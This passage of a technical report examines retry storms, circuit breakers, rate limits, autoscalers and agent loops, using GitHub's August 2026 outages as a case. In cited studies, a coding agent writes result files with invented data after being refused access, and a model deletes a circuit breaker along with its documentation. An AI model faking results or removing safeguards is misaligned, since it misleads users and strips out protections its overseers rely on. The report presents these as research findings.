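| Retry budget with cancellation | 99% | At least 99% | 51–53% |
| Coalescing with cancellation after 10 seconds | 89% | 100% | 100% |

The retry budget restored service on all three models by rejecting retries of calls from the pulse, so it did not help those calls. Coalescing answered every call, but a third to half of the pulse calls got their answers late. Coalescing is better for an agent that cannot finish its task without an answer, while a budget with cancellation is better for an application in which a late answer is useless.

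Cancelling work as soon as a client leaves can prevent coalescing, because the proxy then has nothing to attach the client's retries to. When vLLM did this, the proxy attached no retries, vLLM abandoned more than 6,000 attempts in each run, and service did not recover. Deferred cancellation solves this by waiting ten seconds before stopping the work, which is longer than the client's maximum pause of three seconds. With this delay, the proxy attached 99.6% of retries. Nearly every client came back and the proxy never had to cancel anything, so the test doesn't show how well the method cleans up after clients that leave for good.

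If a proxy uses both a budget and coalescing, it should check for work in progress before it applies the budget. When the budget came first, the proxy refused more than 1,100 retries per run, and over half of them could have joined work still in progress. When the order was reversed, the share of later calls that were eventually answered rose by 8 to 15 percentage points.

Coalescing also requires the proxy to recognize two attempts as the same call. OpenAI's Python library labeled its retries with a count but sent no identifier for the call, so the application had to add one. If several proxies handle the traffic without sharing their records, a retry may reach one that has no record of the original attempt.

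It is uncertain how far these results apply to production. The experiment covered one version of vLLM, one GPU and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The prompts were random tokens, and calls arrived on a fixed schedule whether or not earlier ones had been answered. A real agent usually waits for the model before making its next call, so a fixed group of agents would send fewer new calls as the server slowed, which might help the server recover. The fixed schedule is closer to a service where users or timers keep starting new agents.

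The client's deadline was also stricter than some defaults. OpenAI's library waits up to 600 seconds for each new piece of data, and Zhang and Wang estimate that with this timeout, the same loop could start only once the backlog reached about ten minutes. The library's default of two retries could still sustain the loop at a load of 0.6, because three attempts per call would raise the load to 1.8 times capacity. In this experiment, as in the Copilot incident of August 2026, code completed the feedback loop. The language models supplied the work but did not decide to retry.

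### Limits across many clients and services

Zhang and Wang's proxy counted retries for all clients together. Many systems instead limit retries in each client, which works less well as the number of clients grows. Brooker (2022) simulated the same total traffic divided among 10, 100 and 1,000 clients. One group used token buckets, a form of retry budget in which each retry uses up a token from a limited supply. As the traffic was spread over more clients, each client's bucket, which started full, took too long to empty, so the limit had almost no effect. Circuit breakers instead tripped too early, so clients hardly retried at all.

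This matters for agents because an orchestrator may start thousands of them for short tasks. If 1,000 agents each begin with ten tokens, together they can send 10,000 retries before their limits stop them. Brooker notes that sharing information between clients would change the results but add considerable complexity.

A proxy can hold the shared information instead. *It's Time to Retry* (Zhang and Wang, due to appear at a networking conference in 2027) describes Arolla, a system that treats retry capacity as a resource that clients share. Its proxy limits retries with a token bucket and tightens the limit as the service behind it degrades, so it allows fewer retries when they are least likely to help.

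A shared limit on retries at one service does not stop the services above it from retrying. *How Uber Protects Against Retry Storms* (September 2026) describes a chain of seven services, A to G, each calling the next. If D fails and every service makes two attempts, B receives twice the normal number of requests, C four times and D eight times. A 10% retry budget at every step reduces D's load to 1.1³, or about 1.33, times normal. If only C retries, with the same budget, D's load is 1.1 times normal and the services above it see no increase.

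Uber's method, error ownership, makes C the only service that retries. A service marks an error as its own only if the error started there, and a caller retries an error only if the service it called has marked it. D marks its error, so C may retry. If C still fails, it passes the error up unmarked, and neither B nor A retries. Uber's *Driving innovation at scale* reports that the method stopped an estimated 9.5 million unnecessary requests during an outage in November 2025. It also reduced the average reach of a retry storm from 20 services to 2. This evidence comes from production, but the 9.5 million figure relies on Uber's own estimate of how many requests would have been sent without the method.

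Uber calculates that retries within a 10% budget would raise a service's availability from 99% to 99.99%. The calculation assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as any other request. During an overload, a retry reaches the same full queue as the first attempt, so the benefit is much smaller.

Agents could use the same rule. If a tool's error shows that the fault is further down the chain, the agent's framework could block calls to that tool for a while, regardless of the model's output.

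### Agent loops without a limit

The formula for stable load assumes that retries have a maximum. Huang and colleagues note that a retry policy without one leaves no stable range. An agent in an endless loop adds only a limited number of requests per second if it waits for each response. But if a failing tool traps each new task in such a loop, the load grows as tasks accumulate.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such loops in the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. Their program looked for paths that could repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the agent's stored text, without a reliable limit. It found 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two authors then independently read the code for each one, agreed on 94.6% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects.

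All 68 confirmed cases lacked a strong limit on the loop, because this was a condition for confirming a case. Seventeen were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns. In 26 of the 68, the model's output helped decide whether the loop ended.

LiteRAG's planner calls a model repeatedly until it returns a plan that the code can parse. The code ignores parsing errors, so the loop continues for as long as the plans are badly formatted. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty answer, the code adds an instruction to respond properly and calls the model again, so the prompt grows with each retry. In both programs, the code decides whether to repeat the call based on the model's answer. In a third project, bisheng, the model controls the repetition more directly, because the loop continues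 for as long as the model requests another web search.

The study confirmed these faults by reading code rather than running it, so it shows that the loops can continue indefinitely but not how often they do. The affected projects are 0.7% of the sample. That is probably an undercount, because a review of alerts from two other methods, run on 264 of the projects, found seven faults that the program had missed. The sample included any project with at least one star on GitHub, and many of those may have few users.

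Common frameworks offer limits, such as a maximum number of turns, but developers can leave them out, disable them or put them in the wrong place. For example, a cap on one agent's turns does not limit an outer loop that restarts the agent whenever an evaluator rejects its work. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set a default budget for the whole path and warn developers about any loop it doesn't cover. For retries, that means a single count for the task, shared by the client library, the framework, the model and the orchestrator.

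## Circuit breakers, rate limits and schedulers in front of shared services

A retry budget limits repeated calls but lets every first attempt through. When a service is failing badly, first attempts also do harm, and a circuit breaker stops both them and the retries. Rate limits and schedulers refuse or delay some calls before the service is overloaded. How well these controls work depends partly on what agents do when a call does not go through.

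### The breaker's three states

*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes HiveMind, a proxy for groups of coding agents. The proxy includes a typical circuit breaker, which lets calls pass when it is "closed", as in an electrical circuit.

- **Closed:** The breaker passes every call and records the result. It opens when at least half of the last 20 calls have failed.
- **Open:** The breaker refuses every call with error 503, "service unavailable", and a Retry-After header, which gives the time the client should wait. After 10 seconds it becomes half-open.
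- **Half-open:** The breaker lets one test call through. It closes if the call succeeds and opens for another 10 seconds if it fails.

A shorter record makes false alarms more likely. If 10% of calls fail at random, the chance that at least half fail is about 5% for four calls and below one in 100,000 for 20 calls. But an agent that makes only a dozen calls never collects 20 results, which is one reason to put the breaker in a proxy that all the agents share.

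Some breakers have no half-open state and stay open until someone resets them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a coding task in which two models built such a breaker. A teammate then blamed it for repeatedly opening and closing, which it could not do. Sonnet kept the breaker, but Qwen deleted it along with the document that explained its purpose.

### When every agent returns at once

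Suppose 100 agents share a service that can answer 20 calls a second. Each agent makes a call, works on the answer for 10 seconds and calls again, so the normal load is about 10 calls a second. Calls time out after 2 seconds. A brief fault has opened the breaker, and all 100 agents are waiting for it to close.

The test call succeeds because the service is idle. The breaker closes and the agents send 100 calls at once. The service answers 40 of them within 2 seconds, and the other 60 time out together. Most of the last 20 results are now failures, so the breaker opens again. During the 10-second pause, the 40 agents that got answers finish their work and try their next calls, which the breaker refuses. When the next test call succeeds, 100 agents are waiting again.

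This cycle repeats every 12 seconds and produces 40 answers each time, or about 3.3 a second. The agents need three times as many, and the service could supply six times as many. The original fault is gone, but the breaker keeps opening because the agents all return at once. The test call can't detect this problem because it checks only whether an idle service can answer one call.

Staggering the agents' return breaks the cycle. If n agents return evenly over J seconds to a service that answers c calls a second, the last agent waits about n/c − J seconds. To keep this below a timeout of T seconds, J must be at least n/c − T, which is 3 seconds here. Spreading the return over 10 seconds is safer because the load is then immediately back to the normal 10 calls a second.

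The breaker can also restore traffic gradually. If it admits 5 calls in the first second, 10 in the next and 20 in each second after that, all 100 agents are back within seven seconds. If the service is still faulty, only a few calls fail before the breaker opens again. Meanwhile, the breaker refuses the remaining calls, and if every refusal gives the same waiting time, those agents return together. The proxy should therefore give them different waiting times, though this helps only if the agents follow them.

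### What agents do after a refusal

When a server asks deployed agents to wait before retrying, they often don't do so. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to developers. Their web server returned either a 503 ("service unavailable") or a 429 ("too many requests") and asked for a ten-second wait. None of the services waited ten seconds and then retried. OpenAI's retried the 503 too early and did not retry the 429, Anthropic's retried neither, and xAI's sent its usual batch of overlapping requests. A server log can't show whether this behavior came from a model or from ordinary code.

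Some services also cached the failure. After the researchers repaired a page, OpenAI's service did not request it again for about 25 minutes, and Anthropic's never did during a test of up to 11 hours. This spares the website some load, but users are still told that a working page is broken.

An agent that can only call tools may have no way to wait. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, a simulated rate-limit error and no timer. When the error used GitHub's wording, "Wait before retrying," the agents usually stopped, and they completed 6% of the tasks. When the message also named the call to repeat, they completed 88%. They completed 59% when the message read only "Operation failed," apparently because nothing in it suggested that they should stop.

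These figures measure task completion in an experiment that let an immediate retry succeed. At a real limit, the service could refuse the retry too, so the message that helps one agent finish might add load to a busy service. Code around the model can instead reliably wait before retrying. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) includes rate limits, reset times and backup models among 30 decisions this code has to make.

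Models also misjudge when retrying a call will help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that five of six open models retried after a temporary error at most 37% of the time. But when a service permanently refused access, a coding agent made an average of 7.7 requests with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B. In a third to a half of these runs, it then wrote a result file with invented data. When the researchers added a note that retrying would not help, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The test covered only six tasks per model.

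A larger model does not necessarily cope better with tool failures. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected such failures into tasks run by a 20-billion-parameter model and a 120-billion-parameter one. Average scores fell by 60%, and the larger model kept no greater share of its original score. Results differed between agent frameworks, which suggests, but does not prove, that error handling in code matters more than model size.

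Repeating a call that a rate limiter has refused can't duplicate its effect, because the service never carried it out. Repeating a call that timed out can, because the first call may still be running. In simulations reported in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), leading models duplicated an action in 56% of such cases. When every action accepted an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request, duplicates across all the tested faults fell from 28% to 4%. Agents still have to reuse the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with an invalid key alongside the valid one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid one was labeled an "alternative key string" in the prompt, but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled a "candidate recovery key". Two larger GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly.

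Abandoning a task avoids duplicates but wastes the work already done. On April 15, 2026, Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 Claude Code agents through one proxy with one account key. Three terminated after connection errors, and each had used about 45,000 tokens by then.

### Moving the overload to a fallback

Switching to another provider lets a task continue if the other provider has spare capacity. Suppose two providers can each handle 100 calls a second and each receives 70. If the first fails and all its clients switch, the second receives 140 and fails too. If the first has recovered by then, all 140 may move back and overload it. The load can keep moving back and forth even though the two providers could handle 200 calls a second together. To prevent this, a proxy should send the second provider only the 30 extra calls a second it can handle, and hold or refuse the rest.

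Pandey and Singh ran into this problem in *ContinuityBench* (2026) while testing a proxy that switches between providers. When the main provider failed, 100 conversations moved at once to a fallback that allowed 15 requests a minute. Each refused conversation retried after exactly two seconds, so together they sent thousands of requests a minute. Eventually the proxy ran out of network connections and crashed.

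Pandey and Singh also report that the retries caused a permanent lockout from the fallback. Whether retries can do this depends on whether the limiter counts refused requests. Under the rule in *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a limiter admits a request if it has accepted fewer than L in the past W seconds. Refused requests don't count, so 15 conversations a minute would still get through. A limiter that also counts refused requests could keep every conversation out.

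Pandey and Singh switched to exponential backoff with jitter, and the crashes stopped. But the successful runs used a different fallback provider, so they don't show that backoff would have been enough at 15 requests a minute. Even at the longest wait of about 30 seconds, 100 conversations would send about 200 requests a minute. With perfect timing, serving one request from each conversation at 15 a minute would still take nearly seven minutes.

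The proxy also has to send the whole conversation to the new provider. When it sent only the latest message, the new model never recalled the earlier fact it needed. With the full history, the model recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases, but each request was larger.

### Admission control, priorities and adjustable limits

Admission control limits how many calls are in progress at once. Once the limit is reached, new calls wait until earlier ones finish. A rate limit instead counts calls over a period. Ten calls that each take a minute may occupy the whole service, yet they count as only ten calls a minute.

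HiveMind holds waiting calls in a priority queue that puts urgent tasks first, then those it expects to use the fewest tokens, then the oldest. Short tasks finish quickly, but a long one may never run if shorter ones keep arriving. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) addresses this with Duru, a scheduler that tracks how much each agent slows down compared with running alone and admits starved agents out of turn. Duru improved a measure of fairness for the worst-affected 1% by 44% on average, while total throughput ranged from 92% to 127% of the baseline.

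The best limit changes with the load. Additive-increase, multiplicative-decrease control (AIMD), which also regulates internet traffic, finds that limit by trial and error. The controller raises its limit by a fixed amount while the service is healthy and multiplies it by a fraction when it detects overload. In the example below, two proxies share a service that can handle 20 calls at once. Each proxy adds 1 to its limit per step and halves it after an overload.

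| Step | Proxy A | Proxy B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 6 | 22 (overload) |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| 6 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| 7 | 13 | 8 | 21 (overload) |
| 8 | 6.5 | 4 | 10.5 |

Each overload halves the gap between the proxies, from 10 to 5 to 2.5, and the increases leave it unchanged, so the proxies approach equal shares without exchanging messages. The total keeps oscillating and averages about 16, which leaves a fifth of the capacity unused. The oscillation also lets the proxies find new capacity when it appears.

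This works only if both proxies detect the overload and treat it as one event. If only A receives errors, only A lowers its limit. If a proxy halves its limit for every error in a burst, as HiveMind does, three errors reduce a limit of 16 to 2. A short cooldown after each one would prevent these repeated cuts.

*CONCUR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies AIMD to the number of active agents. A model server keeps the processed text of each conversation in GPU memory. When too many agents are active, the server discards the text of those waiting for a tool and has to process it again when they resume. In one run, this repeated work took 49% of the total time. CONCUR adds two agents when less than 20% of this memory is in use. It halves the number of agents when more than 50% is in use and the text the server needs is rarely there.

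With 256 agents and Qwen3-32B on eight GPUs, CONCUR cut the time to finish from 1,480 seconds with no control to 362 seconds. A fixed limit on requests raised the time to 2,049 seconds, because the server could discard an agent's text while its next request waited. But lowering CONCUR's threshold from 20% to 10% raised the time to 2,894 seconds, almost twice as long as with no control.

### HiveMind's results

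HiveMind combines these methods in a proxy between the agents and the model provider, so the agents' code doesn't change. Besides the breaker, admission gate, priority queue and AIMD controller, it tracks the provider's rate limits and pauses calls when little of the allowance remains. It also gives each agent a token budget, warns the agent at 85% of it, and saves the agent's work and stops it at 100%. When a call fails with a temporary error, HiveMind retries it after a randomized wait that grows with each attempt, or after the delay the provider specifies, so the agent receives a slow response instead of an error.

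Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind with simulated agents and a mock provider. In the table, an agent fails if it doesn't complete all its calls, and wasted tokens are those used by failed agents.

| Workload | Calls allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents failed without HiveMind | Agents failed with HiveMind | Cut in wasted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 50 | None | 0% | 0% | None to cut |
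| 10 agents | 50 | None | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 20 agents | 50 | None | 100% | 10% | 94% |
| 50 agents | 50 | None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 11 agents, based on the April incident | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% | 48% |
| 20 agents, stress test | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 10 agents, sudden delays | 60 | None | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The researchers repeated the 11-agent test with parts switched off to find out which mattered most. Seven agents failed without the automatic retries, one failed without AIMD and the breaker, and none failed without the admission gate or without rate-limit tracking. Nine failed when the admission gate was the only part left on.

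Only the effect of the retries is clearly larger than chance. The complete system lost two of the 11 agents in the main test and none in this one, so a difference of one or two agents means little. The test also favors retries over AIMD, because the errors were random and slowing down does not prevent errors unrelated to load.

The mock setup exaggerates the benefit. All ten agents failed in the 10-agent test even though it included no random errors, so a single refusal from the provider must have ended an agent's run. Real agents often have some built-in retries, such as those in OpenAI's Python library. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying independently would send their requests again at the same time, but they did not test agents that retry with jitter.

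Tests with real models do not show whether HiveMind prevents failures. Ten agents used two model servers running on a local machine, and none failed with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue excess calls instead of refusing them. The tests do show that the HiveMind proxy adds less than 3 milliseconds per request.

Hidden retries are also riskier for tools than for model calls. Repeating a model call mainly wastes tokens, but repeating a payment can charge a customer twice. In Li's simulations, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when calls were retried automatically without the agent's knowledge. A proxy that retries tool calls therefore needs to use idempotency keys or retry only calls that are safe to repeat.

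## Autoscalers under agent load and the GitHub outage of August 2026

Circuit breakers, rate limits and schedulers protect a service by restricting the work that reaches it. An autoscaler instead adds capacity to keep up with the work, so it is the obvious way to handle growing load from LLM agents. But it responds only to what it measures, so if one part of a service is overloaded and the autoscaler measures another, it may add no capacity or even remove some. An autoscaler that measured the wrong part helped start GitHub's outage of August 17, 2026, which lasted almost eight hours.

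### How the Kubernetes autoscaler decides

The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler in Kubernetes changes the number of replicas, which are running copies of a service, according to this formula:

desired replicas = ceil(current replicas × measured value / target value)

Here ceil means rounding up to a whole number. The measured value is often processor (CPU) use, averaged over the replicas, as a percentage of the processor time each one reserves. If ten replicas average 90% and the target is 60%, the formula gives 10 × 90/60 = 15 replicas. If demand stays the same, spreading it over 15 replicas brings the average down to 60%.

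According to Kubernetes, its autoscaler checks the measured value every 15 seconds and by default does nothing if it is within 10% of the target. With a target of 60%, it ignores readings between 54% and 66%. Above that range, it can double the number of replicas at each check, or add four if that is more. It reduces the number only to the highest it calculated in the past five minutes, so a three-minute dip in load removes no replicas.

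The formula corrects the whole error at once, which is a gain of 1. In the linear model, a gain of 1 with a delay of one step produces swings that never die out. Kubernetes reduces this risk by counting replicas that are still starting. Suppose 15 seconds after the change from 10 to 15 replicas, the five new ones are not ready and the original ten are still at 90%. With only the ten readings, the formula would give 15 × 90/60 = 22.5, rounded up to 23 replicas. The autoscaler instead counts the five new ones as using 0%, which makes the average 60%, and leaves the number at 15.

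### When low processor use hides an overload

The formula works only if more demand produces a higher reading, and a bottleneck in front of the replicas can prevent this. If a faulty proxy lets only 44% of requests through to the same ten replicas, with demand unchanged, average processor use falls from 90% to 40%, and the formula gives 10 × 40/60 = 6.7, or 7. After five minutes of such readings, the autoscaler removes three replicas, even though more than half of the users' requests are failing. It stops at seven, where the average is 57%. If the proxy then recovers, demand would take 129% of the seven replicas' reserved processor time.

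This example is an illustration. In its account of the outage, GitHub reported that a component failed to scale up, but not that an autoscaler removed capacity.

The result is worse when each replica has its own bottleneck, such as a proxy that accepts a limited number of requests at a time. Removing a replica then removes its proxy, so fewer requests get through. The reading on the remaining replicas stays at 40%, and the formula gives 7, then 5, 4, 3 and finally 2, with about five minutes between steps. The feedback has become positive because each cut in capacity keeps the reading low enough to cause another.

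Slack (2021) describes an outage in which an autoscaler made this mistake. On January 4, 2021, a network hub run by Slack's cloud provider became overloaded and began to drop data. Slack's web servers spent more time waiting for replies from other services, so their processor use fell, and the autoscaler removed some of them. Engineers who were logged in to those servers to investigate lost their connections.

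Slack's autoscaler also measured the share of worker threads in use. A worker thread handles one request at a time, so this share rose as requests waited. The two measurements gave opposite readings of the same fault, and the autoscaler soon reversed itself and tried to add 1,200 servers in 14 minutes. The program that prepares new servers depended on the same faulty network, and the burst of work pushed it past a limit on open files and a quota at the cloud provider. Many new servers never became usable but still counted toward the group's maximum size. Slack had enough working servers again about two hours after the scale-up began. No LLM agents were involved in the incident.

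Services that run agents are prone to the same problem because they spend much time waiting for models. A request that waits 20 seconds for a model's answer holds a connection and some memory but uses almost no processor time. A server can therefore run out of connections while its processor is nearly idle.

The usual remedy is to measure the resource that is likely to run out. A Kubernetes autoscaler can use several measurements, calculating a number of replicas from each and taking the largest. Suppose that in the example with a proxy beside each replica, the autoscaler is also set to keep the proxies at 70% of their limit on simultaneous requests. With the proxies full, this measurement gives 10 × 100/70 = 14.3, rounded up to 15 replicas, which overrides the 7 calculated from processor use. The service grows to 15, 22 and then 32 replicas, where the proxies are about 70% full and no longer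 reject requests.

At 32 replicas, though, the processors are only 28% busy. If the proxies can handle more requests, raising their limit would be much cheaper than adding replicas. Adding replicas can also do harm when the bottleneck is further down the chain. If requests are piling up because a database is slow, each new replica can send it more queries.

### How the outage of August 17 developed

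GitHub's services communicate through a service mesh, a set of proxies that handle the traffic between them. A proxy that runs beside a copy of a service is called a sidecar, and GitHub's come from a program called Istio. GitHub published a root cause analysis on its status page the same day, which gives this sequence:

1. Traffic reached a new peak at GitHub's Central US data center.
2. An Istio sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests. The autoscaling policy watched the service beside it and ignored the sidecar's own limits, so the sidecar did not scale as it should have.
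3. The failure spread until four machines running the load balancer HAProxy had used up the network flows they could handle.
4. Those machines were on the path that GitHub uses to check users' identities, so authentication became slow or failed across many services.
5. Programs inside GitHub retried failed requests too readily and overloaded the internal load balancers further.
6. Slow replies from one internal service triggered the VS Code retry bug, which raised traffic to the Copilot Token Service from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

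At the worst point, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of the downloads of archives and raw files.

The second step resembles the worked example, except that the autoscaler failed to add capacity instead of removing it. When a sidecar is full, requests to the service behind it stop increasing even as demand grows, so the service's own load can look normal. The Kubernetes documentation describes a related problem. If an autoscaler adds up processor use across a service and its sidecar, the total can look acceptable while one of the two is overloaded. Kubernetes can track the sidecar's processor use separately, but detecting that the sidecar has reached a limit on simultaneous requests requires another metric.

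In Surfing Complexity's *GitHub, autoscaling, and the component substitution fallacy* (2026), Hochstein argues that each service needs its own autoscaling policy because services behave differently under load. He adds that the team that owns the service usually has to write the policy without being expert in autoscaling. Only a load test can show whether the policy works, and a test that stopped below the sidecar's limit would not have found this fault.

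GitHub's descriptions of the cause appear to conflict. On its status page, GitHub calls the autoscaling policy misconfigured, but its chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, writes in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) that no change to code or configuration caused the outage. Both can be true if the policy was already wrong and the new peak exposed it.

### How GitHub recovered

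| Time on August 17 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:28 | Errors begin |
| 13:40 | GitHub posts its first public notice |
| 16:36 | Most services have recovered |
| 18:03 | Actions, which runs automated tests and other jobs, recovers |
| 19:13 | GitHub reports that it has partly disabled retries of token requests |
| 21:02 | The Copilot Token Service recovers |
| 21:15 | GitHub closes the incident |

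Engineers first moved some traffic from Central US to a data center in Northern Virginia. They then paused HAProxy on all four saturated machines at once, and most services recovered immediately. GitHub does not explain why this worked, but the pause probably cleared the connections that were filling the machines.

Retries had meanwhile overloaded the service in Northern Virginia. Engineers reduced the number of retries GitHub's gateways made and blocked token requests at the load balancers with error 403 ("forbidden"). They then let the requests back in one site at a time, so that clients could succeed instead of retrying.

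Hochstein points out in Surfing Complexity that GitHub could not have ended the incident by releasing a new version of VS Code, since millions of copies run on other people's computers. It had to stop the loop on the server side. Changing the gateways' retries required a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before it takes effect. A control that engineers could adjust directly would have avoided that step.

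The token service took almost four and a half hours longer to recover than most of GitHub. Its outage behaved like a metastable failure, with retries keeping traffic high until engineers blocked them. During the last part of the incident, GitHub reported that Copilot still worked normally through its command-line program and the GitHub App. Since people can use the same assistant through all of its clients, this is further evidence that the remaining trouble came from the code of particular clients.

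The status page says the outage lasted 7 hours 47 minutes, while GitHub (2026) gives 7 hours 35 minutes in its availability report for August. Both count to 21:15, but the status page starts at 13:28 and the report at 13:40, when the public notice appeared.

### The outages of August 6 and August 26

Eleven days earlier, GitHub Actions had failed for 10 hours 42 minutes after a routine software update. Installing the update meant replacing running copies of a service, which briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic moved to the other sites and overloaded them. Sidecars ran short of processor time and memory, and the failures spread to caches and other shared systems. Engineers undid the update and confirmed that the new code was not at fault.

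Engineers added capacity and held back incoming work. Recovery then stalled because of a bug. The machines that run jobs were receiving jobs that GitHub had already cancelled, and they kept retrying them instead of taking valid ones, so the backlog grew. Hochstein observes in *GitHub has another tough day* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) that an update changes how a system runs even when the new code is harmless. An autoscaler's target therefore has to leave enough spare capacity for updates as well as for traffic growth. GitHub's planned fixes include adding spare capacity and autoscaling to the affected services.

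On August 26, a burst of events reached GitHub Actions during the daily peak and overloaded a database. The disruption lasted 2 hours 50 minutes. Scaling up the service that used the database would probably not have helped, because every added instance would have written to the same overloaded machine. Engineers switched to a standby copy of the database, which helped only partly, and then reduced the incoming work.

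The existing limits on that work were about 10% too high to protect the database, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident* (2026). Once the service was healthy again, engineers spent almost an hour and a half raising the limits step by step to avoid overloading it again. GitHub acknowledges that it had no automatic circuit breaker to reduce the load at the first signs of stress, and it plans to add one.

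People acted as the controller here by reading the database's measurements, changing the limit and waiting for the effect. An automatic controller would respond sooner, but it would still need a cooldown after each increase.

### How much agents contributed

Agents could have contributed to these outages by adding load, by closing a feedback loop through a model's decisions, or both. The evidence that they added load is much stronger.

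In April, GitHub (2026) attributed its growth mainly to a sharp increase in the use of coding agents since December 2025. Commits (saved sets of changes to code) peaked at 1.4 billion a month at that time. They reached 2.9 billion by August and 7.4 billion by October, a sixfold increase in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

GitHub has also counted some of the agents' pull requests separately. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September. That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, and about six times the March number. These figures imply that the total rose from about 108 million to at most 275 million, and that agents' drafts made up at least 55% of the increase. The agents' true contribution could be higher, since a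 person may open a pull request for code that an agent wrote.

Agents' share of pull requests still doesn't measure their share of load, because one pull request can start a few seconds of tests or several hours of them, and much of GitHub's traffic consists of reading and downloading. GitHub also hasn't published a breakdown of the requests that made up the peak on August 17. Hochstein asks what kinds of requests they were and whether they rose suddenly or gradually. GitHub mentions scraping attacks, in which programs download content in bulk, but lists them among the factors that slowed recovery. Agents very likely brought GitHub closer to its limits over the preceding months, but it is unknown whether they produced that day's peak.

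There is no comparable evidence that a model's decisions closed any of the loops. VS Code's retry bug and the stuck jobs of August 6 were both faults in ordinary code. An earlier GitHub outage, on February 9, also involved ordinary client code. According to a March post by GitHub, it began with new versions of two popular client applications, in which an unintended change raised read traffic more than tenfold. The increase appeared gradually as users updated and combined with other changes to overload a database that GitHub uses for authentication.

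Engineers have some time to add capacity when commits take months to double, but not when a retry bug multiplies traffic within a single incident. Limiting retries is a more practical defense against such a jump than adding capacity, whatever share of normal traffic comes from agents.

Critics put more of the blame on GitHub's planning. Gergely wrote in *The Pulse* in spring 2026 that the load had grown by about 3.5 times over two years, which most services should be able to handle. By July 2025, Google was reportedly preparing for ten times as much code. GitHub began planning for ten times its capacity only that October, and raised the goal to thirty times in February 2026. It was also moving from its own data centers to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which is a risky process even when load is steady.

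Gergely adds that GitHub's competitors GitLab and Bitbucket had fewer outages. This comparison is less convincing because it relies on their load having grown at a similar rate, and Gergely gives no figures for that. The estimate of 3.5 times also predates the August outages, and commits doubled in between. But the criticism about timing still applies, and GitHub largely accepts it. Fedorov calls the August 6 and August 17 outages capacity failures and writes that growth explains the pressure on GitHub's systems but doesn't excuse the outages.

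Capacity planning is itself a control loop, with a delay of months. An autoscaler can start more copies of a service only while there are machines to run them on, and someone has to order those machines long before the load arrives. If load doubles every four months and new capacity takes a year, each order has to cover eight times the current load. GitHub's October 2025 plan for a tenfold increase in capacity was large enough by that standard, and it would have covered the following year's sixfold growth in commits if the capacity had been ready in time. GitHub filled its existing data centers with as much hardware as their power supply allowed. It also raised Azure's share of its load from 12% in May to about 58% in August, so the migration added capacity as well as risk.

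Two of GitHub's five incidents in August 2026 began outside GitHub. A cloud provider's database failed on August 20, and the company that serves one of Copilot's models had a fault on August 27. Load therefore does not explain all five incidents, though The Stack's *1 month, 5 outages* attributes them to too many people and agents straining GitHub's infrastructure.

Hochstein's objection applies to any account that names a single cause. He uses the safety researcher David Woods's term "component substitution fallacy" for the belief that a system becomes reliable once engineers have found and fixed its defective parts. A large system always contains defects and usually keeps running. The August 17 outage required the peak in traffic, the autoscaling policy, the full sidecar, the load balancers and two separate kinds of retry to interact. Agents may have contributed to the peak in traffic,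 but a correct autoscaling policy or stricter limits on retries might have contained the damage.

GitHub is correcting its autoscaling policies to include sidecars and applying retry limits and retry budgets to calls between its services. It also moved a third of Actions jobs to spare machines, which cut peak processor use in an overloaded cache from 98% to 80%. GitHub estimates that this added about three months of headroom. If demand on the cache grew as fast as commits did between April and August, peak use would return to 98% in about five weeks.

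## Language models that control a load balancer

In Chauhan and Pendyala's HAProxy experiment, a model's decisions closed the feedback loop, whereas ordinary code did so in GitHub's outages. The researchers recorded every reading and action. Models above a certain size cut users' errors by about 88%, but most runs also oscillated. When the model removed a faulty server from use, the server's error reading fell to zero. The model treated the zero as a recovery and put the server back into use, and the errors returned.

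### The loop and the fault

HAProxy gives each server a weight, which sets its share of the traffic. Every 10 seconds, the model read each server's weight, status, open connections and errors per second. It could change a server's weight, drain it (stop sending it new requests), enable it again or do nothing. Guardrails limited each decision to three actions, at most one of them a drain, and each weight change to 50 points on a scale of 1 to 100.

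The fleets had three, five, seven or nine servers. Every third server returned an error on 5% of its requests throughout the run, and the others returned none. Without intervention, between 1.4% and 2.0% of all requests failed. A run lasted ten minutes, long enough for 60 decisions.

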